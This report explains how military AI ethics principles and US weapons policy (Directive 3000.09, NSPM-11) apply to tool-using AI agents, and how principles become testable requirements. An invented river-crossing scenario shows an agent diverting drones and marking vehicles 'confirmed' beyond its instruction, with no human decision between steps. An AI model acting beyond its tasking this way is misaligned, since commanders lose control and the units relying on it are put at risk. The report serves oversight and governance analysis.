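# Putting military AI ethics principles into practice for AI agents that act through tools

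## The principles, and how an AI agent works

Military AI ethics principles are short public statements in which a defence ministry or an alliance sets standards for the AI it builds, buys and uses. The United States adopted the best-known set in February 2020, followed by NATO in 2021 and the United Kingdom in 2022. Since then, armed forces have begun to use AI agents. An agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions, carrying them out through tools, reading the results and choosing again. The tools can include a database, planning software, a messaging channel or a drone.

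None of the three sets of principles mentions AI agents of this kind, but all three apply to them because officials wrote them to cover every military use of AI. A programme office that wants to buy an agent therefore starts from principles whose drafters probably had simpler systems in mind.

### Three sets of principles

The American principles began as a recommendation from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The board's *AI Principles supporting document* contains the five words that the department later adopted: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The board worked on the principles for 15 months and consulted AI experts, current and former defence leaders and the public, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. Dana Deasy, then the department's chief information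 officer, said the principles apply in combat and outside it. They cover an agent that drafts travel claims as well as one that handles target files.

Two of the five are brief. "Responsible" means that personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. "Equitable" commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The other three hold most of what an engineer or tester can work with, and their exact wording matters:

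- Traceable: "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, of how its makers developed it and of its operational methods. This includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation".
- Reliable: AI capabilities have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests and assures their safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses across their entire life cycles".
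- Governable: the department designs AI to fulfil its intended functions, with some means of noticing and averting "unintended consequences". It must also be possible to "disengage or deactivate" a system in service that shows "unintended behavior".

"Traceable" is mainly about people's understanding and the documentation of development. It does not explicitly require a log of what a system did. "Reliable" ties all testing to the defined uses, so a good test result is little evidence of how a system will perform in a use that nobody defined. "Governable" covers both noticing that something is going wrong and being able to stop it, which are easy to confuse.

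NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) has five, and they divide the ground differently.

| Subject | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility and Accountability | Responsibility |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias Mitigation | Bias and Harm Mitigation |
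| Understanding and audit | Traceable | Explainability and Traceability | Understanding |
| Testing | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Control and shutdown | Governable | Governability | No separate principle; human control falls under Responsibility |
| Law | No separate principle | Lawfulness | No separate principle; the preamble treats existing law as the foundation |
| Effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-Centricity |

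NATO adopted the American wording on reliability and governability almost word for word, but added "appropriate human-machine interaction" to governability. The British text departs further from the American one. Instead of a shutdown clause, it has a requirement for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" and a rule that the official accountable for a system should not accept it unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks.

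The British wording on audit is also looser, which matters for agents. Defence staff must be able to "audit either the systems or their outputs". Under a literal reading, a British programme could comply by examining only what a system produced, not how it got there. An American programme would struggle to do the same because the American wording mentions methodologies and data sources. But the British drafters came closer than anyone else to describing an agent's effects. They warned in 2022 that "the sorting and filtering of information presented to decision-makers" can blur human responsibility, and that responsibility must stay clear where a system combines parts from several suppliers.

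All three sets of principles remain official policy. On its *Responsible AI* page, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) still tells programmes to align their systems with the department's principles. NATO restates its six principles in a later strategy that covers generative AI, and also applies them to AI-enabled autonomous systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) builds on the five British principles. The binding rules, including weapons policy, are in other documents.

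### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a language model, a large set of learned numbers that takes in text (often images too) and produces text. Ordinary software around the model carries out actions it cannot perform by itself, such as querying a database or moving a drone. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, calls this software scaffolding and lists its parts as tools, memory and planning loops.

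A person first types an instruction. The scaffolding gives it to the model along with standing rules and a list of the available tools, which describes what each tool does and what inputs it needs. The model writes a plan, which may be a numbered list or just an idea of the next step. It then writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs, such as a place name and a range of dates for a search. The scaffolding passes the request to the outside software and adds the result to the text it gives the model. The result might be forty records, a picture or an error message.

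The model then runs again on the longer text. Its output may continue the plan, revise it, or mark the task as finished. The loop continues until the model marks the task as finished, the scaffolding reaches a limit on steps or time, or a person intervenes. The full sequence of tool calls is called the action chain.

By the tenth call, much of the model's input is material that its earlier calls fetched. If the second call returned a report about the wrong bridge, that report is still in the input at the tenth, and every step since may have relied on it.

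The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffolding drops or summarises the older parts, and the summary can omit a caveat. Many agents also keep notes that they can search on later tasks, so a mistake in one task can affect later ones. Information can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. The first agent writes an instruction, and the second runs its own loop with its own tools but receives only the context that the first passed on. When several agents work together, orchestration software assigns the tasks and coordinates the results.

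Tools extend what an agent can compute as well as what it can access and do. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that a language model performs only a limited amount of computation for each token (roughly, each word or piece of a word), so it cannot work out sufficiently complex tasks and will make things up. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites the argument as a reason for caution about military agents. The argument applies most strongly to a model working alone, because an agent can send a hard calculation to a tool such as a route planner and use the answer. It still matters for agents because the model has to pick the right tool, give it the right inputs and understand the result.

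Agents can now carry out long chains of steps. Nichols cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showing that the leading models in 2023 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert four minutes. By August 2026 that task length had passed 16 hours, which is about as far as METR can reliably measure. However, how long a task would take a person is a poor guide to whether an agent will get it right. One recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

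AI agents are quite different from the military AI of 2020. The Pentagon's flagship project then was Maven, which began in 2017. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes Maven as software that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity. At its simplest, such a system is a classifier, which takes in a picture and produces a label. An analyst looks at the same picture and can disagree with the label before anything else happens. A tester can show the system ten thousand pictures with known contents and count the errors.

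An agent chooses which picture to look at next. Its output at one step shapes its input at the following one, and some of its steps change things that other people depend on. The CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), from a Defense Department information centre, puts the difference in terms of agents that decide and "act with minimal human intervention". An agent may well have a classifier among its tools. In that case the label that used to go to an analyst goes to the model, and the next tool call follows from it. (Whether this displaces human judgment or only moves it is a matter of dispute.)

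### Military agents in late 2026

By February 2026 the Department of Defense had counted 378 uses of AI, and those GAO examined included agents. Public information about these agents is patchy and much of it comes from vendors, so it helps to distinguish what people are using from what officials have announced.

Office tools are the largest group of agents. GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025, gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, now including Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official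 statement. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so either the officials were counting different things or one of the numbers is out of date.

Users have also built agents there. Harper reports 100,000 by the spring of 2026. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the total at more than half a million, including over 40,000 from the first week. Google supplies the tool for building the agents and has an interest in a high count. Neither count separates agents that act through tools from assistants that only answer questions about a set of documents. For now the platform runs on an unclassified network. Officials plan to bring the models to secret and top-secret networks, which hold most operational data.

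Army Cyber Command has gone further with fewer agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, which started with about a dozen people and builds agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the agents train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. People check and retrain them, then gradually let them work in the Army's part of the defence network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and that the command intends to loosen their restrictions step by step. Although Eubank is describing his own programme, it is the clearest public case of US military agents acting on a live network. A larger Army effort, Project Griffin, is meant to supply a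 whole set of agents for network defence. By mid-October the Army had narrowed more than 100 proposals to two companies but had not yet announced the awards.

Thunderforge belongs to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. It uses agents for military planning and simulation. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of a Breaking Defense item, says that Thunderforge is deployed with US commands for the Pacific and Europe, where agents take hours to build simulation scenarios that used to take specialists weeks. It also reports that planning teams with the agents finished their analysis of a mission 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. That figure is best treated as a vendor's claim, because the item promotes an electronic book by Scale AI, the company behind the agents, and the figure is also in the headline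 of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The summary credits an independent test to a "leading defense research organization" but does not name it.

Agent Network is the project closest to targeting. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced it in January 2026 as one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in a new AI strategy. The strategy described its scope as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in Defense One, April 2026). A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department launched the network in June. According to its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says the network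 "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

That release is written mostly in the future tense and promises testing "throughout development and fielding", so the safe reading is that Agent Network is a funded project that involves three regional commands and has yet to be used operationally. Among its contractors, Lumbra provides orchestration software and Palantir provides the foundation, which also underlies the Maven Smart System. Maven already has more than 100,000 users, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

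An intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that offices across the department were enthusiastically deploying agents. The official called tracking each agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing them all would be nearly impossible.

### An invented example: vehicles at a river crossing

The following case is invented. Like Agent Network, its agent has access to intelligence databases, but it can also move drones. The department's release does not describe Agent Network as having that ability.

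A patrol reports military vehicles near a river crossing. An intelligence officer at a headquarters instructs its AI agent to confirm the report and prepare a file for the targeting staff, the officers who assess possible targets and recommend what to do about them. The agent has four tools, which let it search the headquarters databases, re-task surveillance drones, edit a shared map that every unit in the area uses, and send messages. Over the next 40 minutes it makes 20 tool calls.

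Calls 1 to 5 are searches that return the patrol's report, two older reports on the crossing, the latest imagery and the positions of friendly units. The imagery is a day old, so the agent diverts a drone from watching a supply road to the crossing (call 6). Two searches of the new pictures (7 and 8) show that trees hide part of the site, so the agent moves a second drone to get another angle (9). It then marks six vehicles on the shared map as "probable" (10). Three more searches cover vehicle types, recent enemy movements and civilian traffic (11 to 13).

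Two of the vehicles then drive away. The agent sends one drone after them (14) and changes the map label for the remaining four to "confirmed" (15). It searches a register for nearby hospitals, schools and other protected sites (16), brings the drone back (17) and searches the newest pictures again (18). Finally, it adds a likely route for the two vehicles that left to the map (19) and submits the file to the targeting staff in a message (20).

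In total, the agent runs 12 searches, re-tasks drones 4 times, edits the map 3 times and sends 1 message. It fires nothing and recommends no strike. Each call on its own is something a competent junior officer might do. But no person makes a decision between the instruction and the finished file. The supply road has gone unwatched for a while, and other units have seen a "confirmed" label and may have acted on it.

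Several phrases in the principles are hard to apply to this chain, starting with "explicit, well-defined uses". If the use is preparing files for the targeting staff, it is unclear whether that includes following two vehicles down a road. The officer neither asked for that nor ruled it out. Defining the use by the tools does not obviously help, since the same four tools could be used for hundreds of other tasks.

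The "data sources" that should be auditable raise a similar difficulty. Documents written before delivery can list the databases the agent can reach, but not the records it selected at call 13. "Relevant personnel" plainly includes the officer who typed the instruction, and perhaps also the crew whose drone left the supply road, a company commander reading the map and the targeting staff. These people would need very different kinds of "appropriate understanding". In British terms, the file is clearly one of the system's "outputs", but it is unclear from the text whether the three map edits and the four drone movements also count.

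The term "unintended behavior" is hard to apply to call 6, when the agent took the drone off the supply road. The designers arguably intended the agent to find fresher imagery when the old imagery was not good enough, but nobody at the headquarters wanted the road left unwatched. The words "disengage or deactivate" also leave a gap, because switching the agent off does not undo the actions it has already taken. If an officer deactivates it right after call 15, one drone is still following two vehicles down the road, and the map still reads "confirmed".

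## Deciding which rules apply to the agent

Before the headquarters in the invented example can buy its river-crossing agent, the programme office has to work out which rules apply to the agent. The 2020 principles apply because they cover all of the department's AI. It is harder to say whether the agent counts as part of a weapon. If it does, a much more detailed set of rules also applies, and three of the department's most senior officials may have to approve the agent. Otherwise, the office has only general rules, most of which are new and not very detailed.

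### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules on weapons that act by themselves. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It binds every part of the department and covers design, purchase, testing and use.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". The classification depends on whether the weapon or an operator chooses the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is or whether it contains AI.

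Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only what an operator has selected, which can be an individual target or a "specific target group". The system may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but all tanks of a certain model do not, so an operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of that model in a valley has not selected a target in this sense.

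The directive also has a category for operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. These pick and attack targets themselves while an operator watches and can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system referred to a "human operator". The 2023 revision dropped "human" but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, it defines an operator as a person. An AI agent therefore cannot be the operator. If an agent picks a target and passes it to a missile, no operator has selected that target. The agent and the missile together would then arguably be an autonomous weapon system, even if the missile on its own would be semi-autonomous.

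Most autonomous weapon systems need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research chief. At the first review the officials check, among other things, that:

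- the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- the system keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks for more input;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets;
- lawyers have done a preliminary review, and there are plans for testing and for following the 2020 principles.

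Reviewers look for demonstrated results at the second review. They also check that someone is monitoring the system's data inputs and use for changes, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

This review does not apply to semi-autonomous systems, to operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, or to systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since added some oversight. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, describes a provision in the fiscal year 2026 bill that requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

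An approved system needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets change enough to take it outside the original approval. A missile's software may stay much the same for years, but a programme might replace the language model inside an agent every few months. Each new model changes the approved algorithms, and the directive does not specify how different a model must be to require another review.

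The directive's exclusions include cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems". The cyber exclusion appears to cover Army Cyber Command's network agents, however autonomous they are.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often say it does. In June 2026 a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive's definition of operator-supervised systems allows for weapons that attack without further input. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version, had already noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the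 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The actual standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads it as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On that reading, a person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The standard is deliberately vague, and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

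### Whether the river-crossing agent is part of a weapon

On a first reading, the directive does not cover the agent, which searches databases, moves drones, edits a map and sends a file. The directive excludes unarmed platforms such as these drones, and the agent has no means of attacking anything.

The agent's work probably falls outside "target selection", which the directive's glossary defines as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". The argument for including it is that the agent labels four vehicles "confirmed" and reports them to the staff who recommend strikes, which looks a good deal like identifying targets. But the targeting staff consider whether anyone should attack, so the agent is probably not identifying targets "for engagement". Even in a weapon system, the directive lists pointing out potential targets to an operator as a semi-autonomous function.

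The directive uses the department's dictionary definition of "weapon system", which is one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. Whether the agent falls under this definition therefore depends more on what its output is connected to than on what it can do. A file that staff officers read is far from meeting the definition, while software that feeds coordinates to a launcher is much closer.

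| What happens to the agent's output | Likely status under the 2023 text | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read the file and assess the targets themselves (the invented example) | Outside the directive | No |
| The targets load into a weapon's controls and an operator selects from them | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | No, but the rules on design, testing, training and legal review apply |
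| A weapon attacks what the agent picked unless a supervising operator stops it | Part of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| A weapon attacks what the agent picked and no operator supervises | Part of an autonomous weapon system | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

These readings of the text are unofficial, but they show how easily an agent's status could change. If another programme connected the shared map to an artillery unit's fire-control software a year after delivery, the "confirmed" label that the agent writes at call 15 would become a target that an operator could click on. The agent would then move from the first row of the table to the second, even though nobody had changed it.

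For this reason, the programme office should record its decision about the agent's status and the connections that the decision depends on. For weapon systems that skip the senior review, the directive already calls for a written determination before development and another before fielding. It calls for nothing similar when an office decides that its system is not a weapon. A written record would arguably be most useful in that case, because no one outside the programme has to check the decision. An office with doubts can ask, through its service's leadership, for advice from the working group that supports the senior review.

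### Rules that apply whether or not the agent is a weapon

The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, is mostly about speed. It includes the line "speed wins", and Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth treating "the risks of imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. (Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.) NOTUS reported that Hegseth also called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components".

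The strategy's passage on responsible AI is about what a model might refuse to do, which is not the subject of the 2020 principles. Hegseth objected to models with ideological "tuning" and to vendors' usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. The passage has little bearing on logs or shutdown.

Agents appear in the strategy mainly as things to build. Its leading projects include Agent Network and Enterprise Agents, which is for office work. The strategy is an instruction from the secretary and binds the department's staff, but it did not repeal Directive 3000.09 or the 2020 principles. A programme manager who skips a required test cannot defend the decision by citing the sentence about imperfect alignment, although that sentence will probably make it harder to ask for more time.

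President Trump went further on 5 June 2026 with a memorandum to all the national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It has four pillars:

- *Adoption*: agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available.
- *Adaptation*: they are to use commercial or open-source AI where they can, from a range of suppliers, and build or customise their own where security or the mission requires it.
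- *Assurance*: they must ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates in line with law and policy. This pillar also deals with testing and with vendors' ability to disable a system.
- *Accountability*: they may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for meeting these obligations.

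The assurance pillar matters most for the river-crossing agent because it applies to every AI technology the agencies adopt. The office therefore does not have to decide first whether the agent is a weapon. The memorandum defines the pillar's four terms but does not mention the 2020 principles, so the office has to match the terms to the principles itself.

| 2020 principle | Closest match in NSPM-11 | Main difference |
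|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliability: performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | The 2020 text also demands explicit uses and testing across the whole life cycle |
| Reliable | Robustness: keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions" | The 2020 text covers only the defined uses |
| Governable | Steerability: being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" towards given objectives | The 2020 text is about fulfilling intended functions and does not mention internal behaviour |
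| Governable | Controllability: being able to monitor operation and outcomes and take corrective action | The 2020 text names disengaging and deactivating; the new term is broader but names neither |
| Traceable | None | |
| Responsible | The accountability pillar | The pillar is mostly about speech, bias, surveillance and privacy |
| Equitable | The ban on embedding ideological bias | The 2020 text is about unintended bias of any kind |

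Controllability works better for agents than the older wording, under which switching the agent off after call 15 would be enough. It covers outcomes and correcting them, so someone must also be able to find and change the "confirmed" label and call back the drone that is following the two vehicles.

Robustness also helps, because an agent will regularly meet conditions that its designers did not list, such as day-old imagery or a target that drives away, and under the 2020 wording a tester has little reason to look beyond the defined uses. Steerability is less clear, because shaping a commercial language model's "internal behavior" could mean retraining it or merely giving it standing instructions, which differ greatly in cost and effectiveness.

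The gap at "traceable" is the most serious. A live display could be enough to monitor an agent's outcomes, but it could leave nothing for an investigator to read a month later. An office that wants auditable records still has to base the demand on the 2020 principle. That principle remains official policy, and Directive 3000.09 incorporates its text. It may change, however, because Trump told agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with the memorandum.

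The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of 2024 and its associated guidance, which had listed prohibited and high-impact uses of AI in national security. It gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to write a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems. That policy would very probably cover an agent that searches intelligence databases, so it could matter more to the river-crossing agent than the weapons directive does. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

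In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also required the department to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, including whether they comply with ethical principles. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department must assess "major" systems, and that a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. An agent that serves one intelligence cell could easily have fewer, even if its files lead to strikes.

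### The awaited update and the dispute over definitions

In NSPM-11 Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. No public text of the update had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The department may have met the deadline by issuing a new version without publishing it. By law it must brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, but the briefing need not be public. A programme office should therefore ask the under secretary for policy which version is in force.

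The order set off a debate about what the new version should cover. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue for a wider definition. They point out that the current one already depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, yet people apply it to the drone or missile that carries out the strike. Orchestration software can combine sensor data, assign targets and determine when to strike, and Bondar and Mande expect it to do so soon without an operator. They argue that if the directive covers only the munition, the software that makes the lethal decision will not be reviewed.

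Bondar and Mande's main evidence comes from Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. A strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people. Ukraine's Delta software already connects the drones and sensors, and the shortage of people is a strong reason to give it more of the work. This is good evidence of pressure towards autonomy, but weaker evidence that orchestration software already selects and attacks targets by itself, which Bondar and Mande mostly describe as a future development.

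They describe the new scope in two ways, and only the second covers the river-crossing agent. Their formal definition covers any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The river-crossing agent falls outside it because it engages nothing. But they also say the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That includes the river-crossing agent, since a "confirmed" label can lead to a strike. It would also include an agent that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. If even a small share of the agents on GenAI.mil met this test, the senior review could not keep up.

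The more cautious Just Security analysis accepts the directive's basic structure but recommends that the Pentagon clarify definitions that are hard to apply. They are hard to apply partly because a weapon's category can depend on policy alone. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. The same hardware could be in either category, depending on procedure. An agent's status could likewise depend on a single setting that determines whether it waits for approval.

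The term "specific target group" is also hard to apply when a group splits up. In the analysis's example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The river-crossing agent has the same problem when two of the six vehicles leave. Suppose the agent were connected to a weapon and a commander had already approved an attack on "the vehicles at the crossing". By following the two that left and relabelling the four that stayed, the agent would in effect be deciding what the commander's approval covered. A tighter definition of the term could specify whether approval lapses when a group splits up.

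The analysis describes it as unclear where agents that "plan, test, and execute" a series of actions belong. It offers no answer and calls on the Pentagon to provide one in the update. Until then, the river-crossing agent remains outside the directive, where the 2023 text appears to put it.

Bondar and Mande's formal definition seems worth adopting because it would remove any doubt about the last two rows of the first table, where a programme might otherwise argue that the missile is only following orders and the agent is only software. The broader version would turn a weapons directive into a general rule for military AI, and the directive's review process is too slow, and its reviewers too senior, for that.

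Neither proposal deals well with the danger that people will act on a bad file from a nominating agent. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. Such errors originate in the data, so a rule about which system selects and engages targets can fail to prevent them, even when a person approves the strike.

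Congress may address this problem before the Pentagon does. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would put the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also specifies what human judgment requires: ways for people to supervise and stop covered systems, monitoring data for their controllers, and records of "target selection data and logic". The records requirement would go beyond the 2020 traceability principle. NOTUS also reports that the draft would ban using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. That wording could cover an agent that prepares target files, even if no one calls it a weapon.

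The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the bill on 8 December. Negotiators often change or drop committee provisions, so a programme office should check the negotiated text rather than rely on the June draft. Even the negotiated text is not binding until it becomes law.

### British and international texts

A British office would start with Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the UK Ministry of Defence's main rulebook on AI. Its first part, which dates from November 2024, is a directive that the ministry and the armed forces must follow, although it is internal policy and not an act of Parliament. The directive covers AI across defence, so it applies to the river-crossing agent whether or not the agent is part of a weapon. Teams must assess a project's ethical risks, and the riskiest proposals go to more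 senior people for approval. This suits a nominating agent better than the American arrangement does, because the level of scrutiny can depend on what might go wrong.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and a group of government experts has worked on the subject for about a decade. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace set a goal of a binding agreement by 2026. As of July 2026 states had not reached one, and the Just Security analysis attributes much of this failure to disagreement over definitions. The experts' draft text and the UN General Assembly's resolutions on the subject are not legally binding. Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to the river-crossing agent, for the same reasons that Directive 3000.09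 probably does not.

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits cover military AI more broadly, including systems that support decisions. They produced a call to action in The Hague in 2023 and a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, fewer than half of the countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not endorse it. All of these are political commitments and are not legally binding.

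The existing law of armed conflict binds states whatever software they use. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions to check what it is attacking. If the targeting staff recommend a strike based on the agent's file, those duties apply to the people who plan and order the strike, even though no rule on autonomous weapons applies to the agent.

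## Turning a principle into requirements that can be checked

The river-crossing agent has to be reliable and governable, among other things, but those words are too vague for the programme office to put in a contract. A supplier would not know how to build a "governable" agent, and a tester would have no basis for failing one that wasn't. The office needs to turn each word into requirements, which are statements about a system specific enough for a test, an inspection or a record to show whether the system meets them.

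Asking engineers to keep the principles in mind is probably not enough. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) cites a 2018 study of software engineering students and professional developers, which found no statistically significant difference in survey answers between those who had read a code of ethics and those who had not.

### From a principle to a piece of evidence

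The procedure has five steps:

1. Take one phrase from one principle.
2. State what the phrase demands of this system in this use.
3. Write a requirement.
4. Name the evidence that would show that the system meets it.
5. Name an owner, the person who must act if the evidence is missing or bad.

Step 2 takes the most thought. The governable principle, for example, includes the phrase "unintended consequences." At call 6 the agent took a drone off a supply road, and the unit that relied on the drone did not know. Applied to this use, the phrase means at least that no unit loses its surveillance without being told. A requirement could read: "When the agent re-tasks a drone, the unit that loses it shall receive a message within one minute giving the drone's new task and expected return." The evidence would be a set of simulated runs in which a tester compares the drones' movements with the messages.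 The owner could be the officer who allocates surveillance at the headquarters, since that officer knows who depends on which drone. One phrase often leads to several requirements, and this one calls for another because the agent might still take the wrong drone.

*An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes ATRACT, a British research project on a drone that helps medics find wounded soldiers and decide whom to treat first. The paper outlines a method, borrowed from usability engineering, for setting requirements that can be checked. The team first defines the context of use, meaning who the users are, where they work, how little time they have and what harm a failure would cause. It then sets thresholds, such as the time to triage a casualty or the accuracy of the advice for each type of wound, and links each threshold to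 test results.

ATRACT has not tested its drone yet, and Lee and colleagues present the usability route partly as something the project could have done. The project instead uses a checklist that draws on the five British principles. The team first answers a few quantitative questions to verify basic compliance, then completes a longer questionnaire in which it writes out its ethical reasoning. Some entries are still far from being requirements. One is that triage recommendations should be "explainable to the users", but it doesn't specify how quickly or in how much detail they should be explained, or how a tester would check this.

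A requirement that sets a numerical threshold must also state the conditions under which the threshold applies. In an example from Lee and colleagues, losing five out of ten casualties might count as poor performance in a fairly calm setting, while saving one out of ten under enemy fire could be a success.

### What the published methods produce

The US Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 is mostly a work plan for the Department of Defense. It has six broad tenets, one of which is the validation of requirements, and assigns tasks under each to particular offices. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) puts the number of these tasks at more than 60. Blanchard and colleagues object that the pathway conveys an institutional attitude but gives no help when principles conflict, leaving hard ethical judgments to practitioners who may lack the expertise to make them.

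The toolkit that CDAO announced in November 2023 is for individual projects. Its core is an assessment called SHIELD, which takes a team through six activities, from setting foundations to monitoring the system in service. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the team writes "statements of concern", each a sentence or two about a risk or an opportunity. The team estimates the impact and likelihood of each one, tracks its priority and proposes ways to deal with it. A statement for the river-crossing agent might be "The agent may treat several reports as independent when they all come from the same patrol." Statements like this are a good starting point for step 2.

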